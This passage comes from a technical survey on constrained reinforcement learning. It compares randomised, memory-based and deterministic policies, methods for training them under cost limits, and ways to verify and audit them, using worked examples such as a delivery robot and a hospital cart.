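A random start can't reproduce repeated coin flips because it chooses among finitely many deterministic policies, each of which produces one sequence of moves. At least one sequence therefore has positive probability, whereas under repeated coin flips every infinite sequence has probability zero.

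Randomising only the actions fails for the hidden coin. As long as the controller has gone only right, there is some chance that it goes left next. With finitely many memory values, that chance cannot fall below some fixed positive value, so the controller would eventually go left with probability one. Under the hidden coin, it has probability 1/2 of never going left.

If the controller randomises only its updates, its first action is always the same, so it cannot produce any of the three behaviours. But Main and Randour prove that a controller that randomises only its start and actions cannot reproduce every policy of this type.

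With unlimited memory, these differences disappear. After $k$ moves to the right and none to the left, the hidden coin goes left next with probability

$$\frac{1}{2(2^k+1)},$$

which is 1/4 at the first step and 1/2050 after ten moves. A controller that can count without limit can reproduce the behaviour by randomising only its actions with these probabilities. This is an instance of Kuhn's theorem, which says that randomising once at the start and randomising at every step are equally powerful. The theorem allows infinite memory and mixtures of infinitely many policies, and requires a controller that remembers what it has observed and done.

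Even when one type of randomness can replace another, the controller may need much more memory. To replace a random start with random actions, it has to track which starting memory values are still consistent with its actions, and which value each would have led to. With ten memory values, all possible at the start, Main and Randour's construction uses up to $11^{10}$, or about 26 billion, memory values. They prove that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. Replacing random actions with random updates takes much less memory, because the controller can draw its action for every possible next state in advance. With ten memory values, 100 states and two actions, 1,010 memory values are enough.

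For many problems, the simplest type, a random start, is enough. The classification requires the same probabilities for every possible run, but a designer usually needs only the same expected payoffs. Main and Randour note that for omega-regular goals and expected long-run averages in finite, fully visible models, a random choice among a few deterministic finite-memory policies can meet any achievable requirement. Against an opponent, the policy may also need random actions or memory updates.

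### Alternating on a schedule

If the limit applies to a long-run average, the controller can often replace the coin with a fixed schedule. The delivery robot can take route a three times, then route b once, and keep repeating this cycle. It takes route b on a quarter of its trips, so its long-run averages match those of the coin-flipping policy. The robot only has to store its position in the four-trip cycle.

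In *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints*, Ross proved that a round-robin policy of this type is optimal when there is one limit and every fixed rule leads to a single set of recurring states. *Time-sharing policies for controlled Markov chains* (1993) proposes a broader class of policies for average-cost problems and reports that this class always contains an optimal policy that is easy to compute and implement.

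A deterministic schedule can also replace randomisation in several states. In the monitoring problem with a centre and two regions, the best memoryless policy randomises in all three states. The agent can instead repeat this cycle: centre, region 1, region 1, centre, region 2, region 2. It then spends exactly two of every six steps in each state. One bit of memory is enough. At the centre, the bit determines which region comes next. In a region, it determines whether the agent stays or leaves, and the agent flips it after each stay.

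Ma and Makowski replace the fixed timetable with feedback. Their controller alternates between two memoryless policies to keep the run's average cost close to a target. For example, the delivery robot could take route b whenever its share of unsafe trips so far is below 10%, and route a otherwise. After an unlucky run of unsafe trips, it would then stay on route a for a long time, whereas a timetable would not change. Ross conjectured that such a "steering policy", as he called it, is also optimal when there is one limit, and noted that it needs almost no extra storage.

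Both approaches can fail on short tasks. If a cycle starts with route b, a single trip has a 40% risk of being unsafe, and an average of 16% of trips are unsafe in a five-trip task. The feedback rule also takes route b on the first trip, because no trip has yet been unsafe. Putting route b last in each cycle keeps the expected share of unsafe trips at or below 10% whenever the task ends, but tasks of up to three trips then gain no on-time deliveries.

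Discounting causes the same problem because early trips count more. With a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, the discounted share of unsafe trips is 11.6% if route b comes first in the cycle and 8.5% if it comes last. A schedule is therefore best when the service runs for a long time, the limit applies to its average, and nobody gains by predicting its next move.

### Pseudo-random numbers

Most software uses a pseudo-random generator instead of true randomness. The generator starts from a number called the seed and, at each step, deterministically computes an output and updates its stored value. A controller that uses one is therefore a deterministic policy with extra memory. If the seed is random, the controller randomises only at the start, so by Main and Randour's classification it can't exactly reproduce repeated coin tosses.

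In practice, the difference may be too small to matter. A generator with 64 bits of memory can go through up to $2^{64}$ values before it repeats, which would take about 585 billion years at one draw per second. With 16 bits, the sequence repeats within about 18 hours.

When only chance determines what happens, the seed doesn't have to be secret, and publishing it lets an investigator replay the controller's choices after an accident. The outputs must have the right frequencies and must not be correlated with anything else that affects the run. The designer also has to check what happens on a restart. If the delivery robot restarts before every trip with the same seed, it draws the same number and takes the same route each time. If that is route b, 40% of its trips are unsafe.

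Against an opponent, the seed and the stored value must both be secret, and past outputs must not reveal future ones. Many generators designed for simulation don't meet the last requirement, because an observer can reconstruct the stored value from enough output. A cryptographic generator is built to prevent this. But if the smuggler can read the inspector's memory, he can compute every later choice, whichever generator she uses. With a physical coin, he would learn only about past tosses, since the next result isn't stored anywhere.

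### Tightening the limit

A designer who wants to avoid randomizing can impose a stricter limit that a deterministic policy can meet. Suppose the probability of arriving late must be at most 10% after every delay, as well as at the start of the day. The commuter then has to cycle after the second delay, because another attempt at the train could lead to a third, after which the chance of being late is at least 32%. The best policy is to try the train twice and then cycle. The commuter is then never late, but the trip takes 2.1 minutes longer on average than under the best policy for the original limit. If the commuter can neither randomize nor count delays, the only policy that meets the original limit is to cycle every day, which adds another 2.2 minutes.

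Jiang and colleagues describe early training methods that replaced a limit on the whole run with limits on individual states and actions. The replacements were usually stricter, so they guaranteed safety but could reduce the reward. A penalty for breaking the limit can have a similar effect. On the ten-state model, suppose each late arrival counts as $L$ extra minutes. After two delays, the commuter compares 30 minutes of cycling with an average of $25 + 0.237L$ minutes by train. If $L$ is below about 21, always trying the train is best, and only 87% of trips are on time. If $L$ is higher, cycling after two delays is best, and every trip is on time. No value of $L$ makes a policy with exactly 90% on time better than both. Jiang and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty for exceeding a budget, if set high enough, keeps the probability of exceeding it below any chosen level.

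Tightening the limit makes sense when the loss is small, when the controller must be a table that an auditor can check state by state, or when people would object to the risk that the original limit allows on individual runs. If the requirements include a minimum level of performance, the designer has to check that a policy can still reach it under the stricter limit.

| Remedy | Average over runs | Single run | To store | To check |
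|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger state with a fixed rule | meets the requirement if a fixed rule on the product model does | can meet a budget or complete a goal every time | the added information | the product model and the updates |
| One coin at the start | can match any achievable set of finite expected payoffs | keeps the chosen policy, even if it is the riskier one | which policy was drawn, and that policy's memory | each policy and the odds |
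| Coins in a few states | can meet any achievable limits on expected discounted cost | depends on the tosses, so an unlucky run may exceed the limit | nothing | the odds in each of those states |
| Schedule | can meet a limit on a long-run average | close to the average on a long run, but not on a short one | the position in the cycle | the order of the cycle and the length of the task |
| Pseudo-random generator in place of a coin | nearly the same as the coin | nearly the same as the coin | the generator's current value | seeding, restarts and, against an opponent, secrecy |
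| Tighter limit with a fixed rule | meets the original limit with less reward | whatever the tighter limit promises | nothing | that the tighter limit implies the original and that the rule meets it |

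## Training policies that keep their limits when deployed

The remedies in the previous section assume that the designer can calculate what each policy costs. When nobody knows the transition probabilities, a learning algorithm has to find the policy from trial runs instead. Most of these algorithms turn the limits into penalties. If a policy $\pi$ has expected reward $V_0(\pi)$ and expected costs $V_i(\pi)$ with limits $d_i$, they maximise

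$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_0(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(V_i(\pi) - d_i\big).$$

This expression is the Lagrangian, and the weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ are its multipliers. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current weights and adjusting the weights with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\,(V_i(\pi) - d_i)\big).$$

Each limit's weight in the Lagrangian rises while the policy violates that limit and falls while there is room to spare. For fixed weights, the Lagrangian is a single reward, so any standard learning algorithm can maximise it. But a single reward always has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic, while the best policy under limits may need memory or randomness.

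### Why training can swing forever

In the delivery robot example, at most 10% of trips may be unsafe. Route a scores $0.5 + 0.1\lambda$ and route b scores $0.6 - 0.3\lambda$, so b scores higher when the weight $\lambda$ is below 0.25 and a scores higher when it is above. Each round of training on b raises $\lambda$ by $0.3\eta$, and each round on a lowers it by $0.1\eta$. Once $\lambda$ reaches 0.25, training therefore alternates between the routes, with about three rounds on a for every round on b.

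Averaged over the rounds, 10% of trips are unsafe and 52.5% are on time, the same as under the best policy. But each round's policy is either "always a" or "always b", so a designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment and keeps the latest policy has about a one-in-four chance of deploying a robot that is unsafe on 40% of its trips.

Even at the right weight, $\lambda = 0.25$, the Lagrangian doesn't determine the probability with which a policy should choose each route, because both routes score 0.525 and so does every random choice between them.

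In the monitoring problem, where an agent must spend a third of its time in each of two regions, training can swing between policies without ever reaching a feasible one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues work out the optimal behaviour for different weights on the two regions. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the centre, which leaves too little for the regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy is optimal, so optimality doesn't identify one that solves the constrained problem. They also cite a theorem that the penalised problem, at the best weights, has the same optimal value as the constrained problem. An algorithm can therefore converge to the right value without ever producing a policy that achieves it.

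One solution is to average all the policies from training, but this requires storing every policy, because averaging neural networks' parameters doesn't average their behaviour.

### Giving the policy the weights

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the swing and move it into the deployed controller. They add the multipliers to the state, so that one network learns what to do for every combination of state and weights:

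1. During training, draw states and weights at random, and train the network to maximise the Lagrangian for those weights. The weights don't follow the update rule at this stage.
2. At deployment, start with all weights at zero and run the network for a fixed number of steps.
3. Raise the weight of each requirement that the agent fell short of in those steps, lower the others, and repeat for as long as the agent operates.

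The weights act as memory. In the monitoring problem, each weight records how far the agent's time in a region falls short of the requirement, and the agent goes there when the shortfall is large enough. The policy is memoryless on the enlarged state, as in the product construction, but it works only while the weights keep changing. If an engineer exports the network with the weights frozen at their last values, the policy becomes one of the infeasible rules again.

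Their theorem guarantees that the long-run averages along a run meet every limit with probability one, and that the expected long-run reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ bounds how far a single step's cost can be from its limit. The theorem assumes that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, and that the average cost in each block of steps is an unbiased estimate of the policy's true average.

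A guarantee on long-run averages still allows many unsafe trips early on. If the delivery robot updates its weight after every trip with $\eta = 0.01$, its long-run reward is within about 0.4 percentage points of the best. But the weight starts at zero, and the robot takes route b until the weight reaches 0.25. This takes roughly 85 trips, about 34 of which end unsafely. With $\eta = 0.1$, it takes only about nine trips, but the reward bound loosens to four points. Starting the weight above 0.25 is a better fix, since the starting value does not affect long-run averages.

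In the three-state monitoring problem, the trained agent switched between never staying in a region and always staying there, but its time there averaged one third. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues compared this with the usual method, which adjusts the policy gradually as the weights change. With the usual method, the weight passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds of ten steps, but the policy responded only about 8,000 rounds later because it had to relearn what to do. Such delays make the temporary violations larger.

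They also tested a continuous version, a square area with four regions where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met all four requirements.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, use a similar idea to limit violations while the agent is still learning. They add the accumulated violation $z$ to the state and define a penalty $\Phi(z)$, which is zero when the agent is within its limit overall, grows quadratically when the excess is small and grows linearly when it is large. At each step, the agent receives its usual reward minus the change in $\Phi$. These changes add up to the final value of $\Phi$, so the total penalty over the run depends only on the excess left at the end.

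The reward function on the enlarged state stays fixed, whereas changing multipliers would keep altering it. The algorithm can therefore plan as if there were no limits and always take the action that looks best for the current state, debt and position in its planning cycle. It doesn't need to randomize its actions because it tracks the debt.

Yu and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps, with high probability, both the total violation and the total shortfall in reward grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Running for a hundred times as many steps therefore cuts the bound on the average violation per step to about a tenth. Earlier efficient algorithms for the same class of models had bounds of order $T^{2/3}$. The result covers models with finitely many states in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under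 every policy. The designer must also know the rewards, the costs, and the margin by which some policy can satisfy the limit.

### Deploying the likeliest action

Other training methods do converge to a randomised policy. Engineers then often remove the randomness before deployment by always taking the most probable action. This is usually harmless when the policy only has to maximise a single reward, but when it must also stay within a limit, removing the randomness can make it break the limit it was trained to meet.

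Suppose the operator of the delivery robot requires 75% of trips to be safe. The best policy takes route b with probability $0.25/0.4 = 0.625$. Route b is the more likely action, so the deployed robot always takes it, and only 60% of its trips are safe.

| Required safety | Trained probability of b | On time, as trained | Likeliest action | Safe, as deployed | On time, as deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
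| 90% | 0.25 | 52.5% | a | 100% | 50% |
| 81% | 0.475 | 54.75% | a | 100% | 50% |
| 79% | 0.525 | 55.25% | b | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 0.625 | 56.25% | b | 60% | 60% |

Lowering the requirement from 81% to 79% barely changes the trained policy, but it cuts the deployed robot's safety from 100% to 60%. At a requirement of 75%, the deployed robot is on time more often than the trained one, so its reward is higher, and a team that looks only at reward could mistake the error for an improvement.

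Safety also falls, though by less, if the software makes the likelier action even more likely without always choosing it. For example, squaring the two probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one raises the probability of b from 0.625 to about 0.735 and lowers safety to about 71%.

With two or more limits, there may be no safe threshold. A robot at the hub might need to choose between two stations with equal probability so that it visits both. If it always takes the most likely action instead, it will visit only one, and rounding errors in the network may determine which. Taking the average action can be even worse. If a vehicle passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability, the average action would steer it straight into the obstacle.

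### Noise that can be switched off

Some randomness in a trained policy helps it meet a limit, but some is noise that the learning algorithm adds so that the agent tries new actions. A designer may well want to remove that noise after training. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues study when this is justified in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025). They start from a deterministic policy with adjustable parameters, such as a linear controller, and add noise either to every action or, once per run, to the parameters. At deployment they set the noise to zero.

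Their algorithm also stops the swinging, by subtracting $\tfrac{\omega}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i^2$ from the penalty terms, where $\omega$ is a small positive constant. With the best weights filled in, the policy then maximises

$$V_0(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\omega}\sum_i \max\big(0,\ V_i(\pi) - d_i\big)^2.$$

For a delivery robot that can toss a coin, this has a single best probability for route b, but the policy exceeds the limit slightly, by $0.25\,\omega$. With $\omega = 0.04$ and a 10% limit, 11% of trips are unsafe. The designer can correct this by training with a slightly stricter limit, as Montenegro and colleagues recommend.

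If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions, switching it off changes each expected cost by at most

$$L\,\sigma\sqrt{d},$$

where $L$ measures how sharply the costs respond to small changes in the policy. With $L = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and four dimensions, the change is at most 0.2.

The bound requires $L$ to be finite. Suppose the delivery robot takes route b whenever a steering signal is above zero. If training sets the signal to 0.32 and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the robot takes route b on about 62.5% of trips. Without the noise, it takes route b on every trip, which is the same error as always choosing the most likely action. The cost jumps when the signal crosses zero, so no finite $L$ exists.

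Montenegro and colleagues prove that the final deterministic policy approaches the best one under several further assumptions. One is that whenever a policy is far from the best for the current weights, the Lagrangian's slope is steep enough to keep training from getting stuck. If $\omega$ and $\sigma$ both shrink in proportion to a target error $\epsilon$, the number of training runs grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-6}$ in the best case and $\epsilon^{-8}$ in the worst, so halving $\epsilon$ takes 64 to 256 times as many runs. They report $\epsilon^{-18}$ for Rozada and colleagues' method, which learns a deterministic policy without adding noise.

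These rates don't ensure that the error bound shrinks to zero, because it contains a term proportional to $\sigma/\omega$, which stays constant if $\sigma$ and $\omega$ shrink in proportion. The term vanishes only if the noise $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $\omega$. With $\sigma$ proportional to $\epsilon^2$, the same formula gives between $\epsilon^{-8}$ and $\epsilon^{-10}$ runs.

"Best" here means best among the deterministic policies that the chosen parameters can express. Montenegro and colleagues also assume a saddle point, which hides how much this restriction leaves out. The assumption means that for some weights, a deterministic policy that maximises the Lagrangian is also feasible and optimal among the deterministic policies under the original limits. The delivery robot has no saddle point among its two fixed rules. With a 10% limit, the Lagrangian's maximum is at least 52.5% for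 every weight, while the best feasible fixed rule achieves 50%. The robot loses exactly this difference of 2.5 percentage points by not randomising.

More generally, if the parameters can express an optimal fixed rule for every choice of weights, a saddle point exists only when the best feasible fixed rule earns as much reward as any feasible randomised policy. The theorem therefore excludes problems in which using a fixed rule loses reward. It applies most naturally to atomless models, where fixed rules can match any randomised policy.

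In the experiments, switching off the noise did little harm and often helped:

| Task | Limit on average cost | Effect of switching off the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world with walls | 0.2 | almost none |
| Linear control in two dimensions | 0.9 | with noise on the actions, cost fell markedly and the policy kept the limit consistently |
| Robot controlled by velocity and acceleration | 1,000 | smaller violations, especially with noise on the parameters |

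Montenegro and colleagues trained a walking robot and a swimming robot in simulation with five noise variances, from 0.01 to 1. The gap in cost between the noisy and the deterministic policy widened as the variance grew. An intermediate variance gave the best deterministic policy within the cost limit, since noise also helps the agent explore.

The control tasks favour deterministic deployment because their costs are quadratic or measure energy use. If the cost of an action is its square, removing noise with variance $\sigma^2$ lowers the expected cost of each step by $\sigma^2$. The results provide little evidence about tasks in which the policy has to divide its runs between two quite different behaviours.

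### Learning from recorded data

An earlier experiment found a large advantage for randomised policies. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained networks on recorded runs, with no chance to try new actions. The network receives a target reward, a target cost and the recent history, and predicts the next action. On five simulated robot tasks, the version that draws its action from a Gaussian distribution averaged a cost of 0.72, where 1 is the limit. A version that outputs a single action averaged 4.55, with a slightly higher reward.

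Most of that difference comes from one task with a simulated car, where the deterministic version had a cost of 17.53, compared with an average of 1.30 on the other four tasks. The deterministic version still exceeded the limit on four of the five tasks, while the randomised version exceeded it on none.

Liu and colleagues suspect that randomness protects against mistakes about actions missing from the data. In their example, the data cover two safe actions, and the network wrongly predicts that a third is safe and more rewarding. The third action has a cost of 10. A deterministic policy always takes it, while a policy that takes it half the time has an expected cost of 5. Randomness helps here because the network is wrong, so better data could remove the need for it. It also only halves the expected cost, so both policies break a limit that forbids the third action altogether.

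### Training a coin toss on purpose

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose a policy that tosses a biased coin between two actions in each state. The two actions and the bias can differ from state to state. Their chance constraint requires that, from every safe state, the next $T$ states all be safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They prove that some optimal memoryless policy has this coin-tossing form if the rewards and the dynamics are continuous and the set of actions is closed and bounded.

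To see why two are enough, let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the optimal policy afterwards, and let $P(s,a)$ be the probability that the next $T$ states are then safe. The policy has to solve

$$\max_{a_1,\,a_2,\,w}\ w\,Q(s,a_1) + (1-w)\,Q(s,a_2)$$

subject to

$$w\,P(s,a_1) + (1-w)\,P(s,a_2) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If we plot each action by its safety and reward, as earlier sections did for whole policies, the best feasible mixture lies on the edge of the achievable region, where two actions are enough. When $\alpha = 0$, every action the policy takes must be safe with probability one, so it can choose the safe action with the highest reward without randomizing.

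The theorem compares only memoryless policies, although a chance constraint may also call for memory.

Learning how to randomize separately in every state is hard, so Shen and colleagues mix whole policies instead. They use an existing algorithm to train one policy for each of several risk levels, measure each policy's reward and risk, and find the best mixture with a linear program. The best mixture never needs more than two policies. Mixing helps where the reward of the best deterministic policy rises at an increasing rate as the permitted risk grows. For example, if the best deterministic policies earn 10 at a risk of 5%, 12 at 10% and 20 at 15%, choosing between the first and the last with a fair coin toss earns 15 on average at a risk of 10%.

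In the first test, a point had to reach a goal beyond two circular danger zones, with a narrow gap between them and random disturbances along the way. With the probability of entering a zone at 17%, the best deterministic policy went around both zones and had a mean reward of 0.87. A policy that sometimes risked the gap entered a zone equally often but had a mean reward of 1.83. The advantage disappeared at a permitted risk of about 22%, where the deterministic policy could use the gap too. Varying the delivery robot's limits produced the same pattern.

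They then used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals and avoid hazards. They fixed the positions of the obstacles so that a solution always existed. For each of two well-known algorithms, CPO and PCPO, they trained policies at ten cost limits between 40 and 180 and combined pairs of these policies. At equal cost limits, the combined policies earned clearly more reward wherever the reward curve bent upwards, but not elsewhere. Two further algorithms and a second robot gave similar results. The gains appear only in plots, with three to five random seeds per algorithm, and the combined policies varied more from seed to seed. The method also multiplies the amount of training, since each of the ten policies took 20 million steps.

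Their linear program's forecast is correct if the controller draws one policy at random at the start of each run and keeps it. But their controller draws again at every step, which can change the reward and the risk. In the example with two danger zones, constant switching between the detour and the gap could steer the point into a zone. A designer should either draw once per run, if the limit allows that, or measure the combined policy separately, as Shen and colleagues did in Safety Gym.

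CPO and PCPO limit an expected cost, not the probability of ever being unsafe. Shen and colleagues prove that a limit on the discounted number of unsafe steps implies the chance constraint if the discount factor is close enough to 1 and $T$ is short enough, but they give no rule for choosing either. They also bound the effect of learning from a finite sample. If training aims for a risk that is lower than necessary by a margin $m$, an update based on $N$ observed steps gives a feasible policy with probability at least

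$$1 - e^{-2Nm^2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $m = 0.05$ and the experiments' discount factor of 0.995 for safety costs, reaching 99% confidence takes about 37 million steps per update. Each training epoch had 40,000 steps.

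## Auditing fixed rules, and auditing policies that remember or randomise

Someone has to check that a trained policy stays within its limits before anyone relies on it. Many engineers want a fixed rule because they expect it to be easier to check.

### What people hope to gain from a fixed rule

A common complaint about randomised policies is that they are unpredictable. McMahan, who developed the approximation scheme for deterministic policies, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. He describes deterministic policies as predictable, easy to implement and effective when several agents have to coordinate. Montenegro and colleagues say that real applications often require deterministic policies for "reliability, safety, and traceability".

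Researchers who write policies as decision trees, which use a series of yes-or-no tests on the state to choose an action, care most about explanation. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) observe in *dtControl2+ε* that automatically built controllers usually come as tables, sometimes with millions of rows. Engineers are reluctant to use a controller they can't understand, because they can't sensibly maintain or certify it.

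In one example, a robot on a hillside must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it south. A decision tree that reproduces the optimal controller exactly has 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that don't matter, such as those in places the robot never reaches, cuts the tree to 21 nodes. If the designer accepts a probability of success up to 0.001 lower, five nodes are enough. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, right to the far edge, and then down.

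A designer with a safety limit should be careful with that tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.01, nearly half of the benchmark problems need only a single-node tree, but if the limit on unsafe runs is 1%, the simplification alone could use up the whole allowance. Some of these small trees also lead to random choices, because the controller picks uniformly at random among the available actions when the tree's action isn't available in the current state.

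Kinská and colleagues add that explainability may become a legal requirement, and Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, call explainable controllers essential from a legal perspective. But a duty to explain decisions does not forbid memory or randomisation. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, calls for high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and a system can do this as well with a randomised policy as with a fixed rule. When a standard is said to demand a deterministic controller, the wording is worth checking, because a requirement to record every decision leads to a different design from a requirement to give the same output for the same input.

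Most of these arguments favour determinism and have little to do with memory. McMahan's own deterministic policies may depend on the whole history. What an auditor needs to know differs between the classes:

| The auditor wants to | Fixed rule | Deterministic with memory | Randomised, without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| predict the next action | the state | the state and the memory value | impossible, except for the probabilities |
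| replay an incident | the states | the states and the starting memory value | the states and the seed or the draws |
| explain one decision | the state | the state and what the memory value stands for | the state, the probabilities and the draw |

McMahan's car would be alarming because it tosses its coin in traffic. If a car only tossed a coin before departure, to choose between two routes, it would then drive as predictably as any other.

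Either fixed or randomised rules can work better for coordination. If every robot in a warehouse keeps to the right, two that meet in a corridor can pass, but if each picks a side by coin toss, they block each other half the time. Randomising works better when two identical robots reach a doorway at the same moment and see the same thing. Under a shared fixed rule, either both wait or both go and block each other, every time. If each robot instead goes with probability 1/2 in each round, exactly one goes in half of the rounds, so it takes two rounds on average for one to get through.

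### From a policy to a Markov chain

Once the designer has settled on a policy, no choices remain in the model, only chance. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each possible next state. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, build it like this for a fixed rule:

1. Start in the initial state and query the policy for its action.
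2. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
3. Repeat for each new state until no new ones appear.
4. Compute the probability that the chain ever reaches an unsafe state.

The chain contains only the states this policy can reach, which may be a small part of the model. In the last step, a program called Storm computes the probability from the whole chain instead of estimating it from simulated runs.

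Suppose a hospital cart is in a crowded corridor. If it pushes through, it reaches its goal with probability 0.5, hits someone with probability 0.1, and otherwise makes no progress and has to choose again. If it takes a detour, it always arrives safely. Let $v$ be the probability that the cart ever hits someone. Under the fixed rule "always push through",

$$v = 0.1 + 0.4\,v,$$

so $v = 1/6$, or about 16.7%.

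A memoryless randomised policy also gives a Markov chain. Its transition probabilities are averages over the actions:

$$P^\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

If the cart tosses a fair coin between pushing and the detour, each decision leads to a collision with probability 0.05 and to another decision with probability 0.2. The overall collision probability $v$ therefore satisfies $v = 0.05 + 0.2v$, which gives 6.25%. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) uses this formula for policies that run on quantum circuits, where measurement makes the actions random. Of the four kinds of hardware noise tested, two always made the policies worse, while a little of another sometimes improved them.

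A policy with memory also gives a Markov chain, because it is memoryless on the product model. Each state of the chain is a pair consisting of a state of the original model and a memory value.

Suppose the cart pushes once and then takes the detour if it is still in the corridor. It needs one bit of memory to record whether it has already pushed. The probability of a collision is $v_0 = 0.1 + 0.4\,v_1$ before the first push and $v_1 = 0$ afterwards, so the overall probability is 10%.

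| Policy | States in the chain | Probability of hitting someone |
|---|---|---|
| Always push through | 3 | 16.7% |
| Fair coin at each decision | 3 | 6.25% |
| Push once, then take the detour | 4 | 10% |

With $m$ memory values, the chain has at most $m$ times as many states as the model. In this example the maximum is six, but two of the state-memory pairs never occur. The coin adds no states here. Storm could check all three policies in the same way.

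An auditor can inspect a fixed rule state by state, but it is still worth computing the rule's probability of a violation, because a rule can make the correct decision in most states and still be unsafe. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small neural networks that drive a simulated taxi. The taxi had to finish two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. On the easier task of just finishing two jobs, two networks chose an optimal action in only about 39% of the states and still succeeded with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result.

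The certificate also covers only the modelled task. All six networks written for two jobs finished both with probability 1, but when Gross checked the same networks on three jobs, two of the networks finished with probability 0.

If the policy is slow to query, an auditor can often stop before querying every state. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) compute two safety estimates for every state, an optimistic one that assumes the best action wherever the policy hasn't been queried and a pessimistic one that assumes the worst. They query the policy where the choice of action most affects safety, fix those decisions in the model, and recompute. Suppose a warehouse model has 1,000 states, and the action affects safety only in the 20 next to a staircase. If the policy acts safely in those 20, even the worst behaviour elsewhere can't cause a fall, so 20 queries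 are enough to prove the policy safe. A faster version groups similar states and tests only some from each group, but it can miss unsafe decisions.

The states in the chain can also help explain the policy. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, sort them into groups, such as critical and uncritical states, and measure which of the network's neurons tend to be active together in each group.

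### What gets harder with memory or a coin

Memory makes the chain larger. A model with 10,000 states and a policy with eight memory values can give 80,000 state-memory pairs, and the auditor may have to query the policy in each of them. With eight memory values, Pranger and colleagues' 20 queries at the staircase could become 160.

Randomisation can also enlarge the chain, because the chain has to include the next states of every action the policy might take. If the policy gives every action some probability, the chain covers every state reachable in the model. The auditor also needs the probabilities themselves. One query shows what a fixed rule does in a given state, and one is also enough for a randomised policy if the software reports the probabilities. If it returns only actions, the auditor has to estimate the probabilities by querying the same state repeatedly.

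Estimates need a safety margin. Suppose the delivery robot takes route b with probability 0.25, which makes exactly 10% of its trips unsafe. After 1,000 queries, the 95% confidence interval for that probability is about 0.25 ± 0.027, which puts the share of unsafe trips between 8.9% and 11.1%. The auditor can't certify a 10% limit because the interval extends above it. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many queries, so it may be easier to lower the probability of route b a little.

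The tools for large neural networks are less flexible than the chain calculation. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that most existing methods are "step-wise and memoryless". A step-wise method takes a region of possible inputs, such as all sensor readings within some error of a given one, and checks whether the network selects an unsafe action anywhere in it. It doesn't follow the run any further, so small errors can still add up to a violation. Only three of the methods in the survey's comparison consider whole runs.

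Their main example also assumes determinism. A robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the check is that "forward" never gets the highest score of its three actions. This check works if the robot always takes the highest-scoring action. But if the scores are probabilities and the robot draws its action from them, a network that gives 0.3 to forward, 0.4 to left and 0.3 to right passes the check, and the robot still drives into the obstacle 30% of the time. For a randomised policy, the check has to limit the probability of going forward.

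Memory is harder to audit when it is stored as numbers inside a neural network rather than as a short list of values. A recurrent network passes these numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next. An auditor wants to know whether any hidden state that can occur leads to an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues explain that existing methods usually also examine hidden states that cannot occur, because nobody has a practical way to tell which ones can. The methods may then report violations that could never happen. Converting the network into a finite machine first avoids this in principle, but the number of memory values can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state.

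### Testing by sampling

When nobody can build the chain, the remaining option is to run the policy many times and count failures. If a run fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
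|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If one run fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and with two failures it is about $6.3/n$.

The same formula applies to a fixed rule, a policy with memory and a policy that randomises. It requires runs that are independent and resemble those in deployment, so memory can make testing take longer. Suppose a delivery robot picks a route at random each morning and makes 100 trips along it that day. A test of 3,000 trips then contains only 30 independent runs, one per day. If none of the 30 days has an unsafe trip, the auditor can conclude only that fewer than about 10% of days contain one. Counting the trips as independent runs would wrongly give a bound a hundred times lower.

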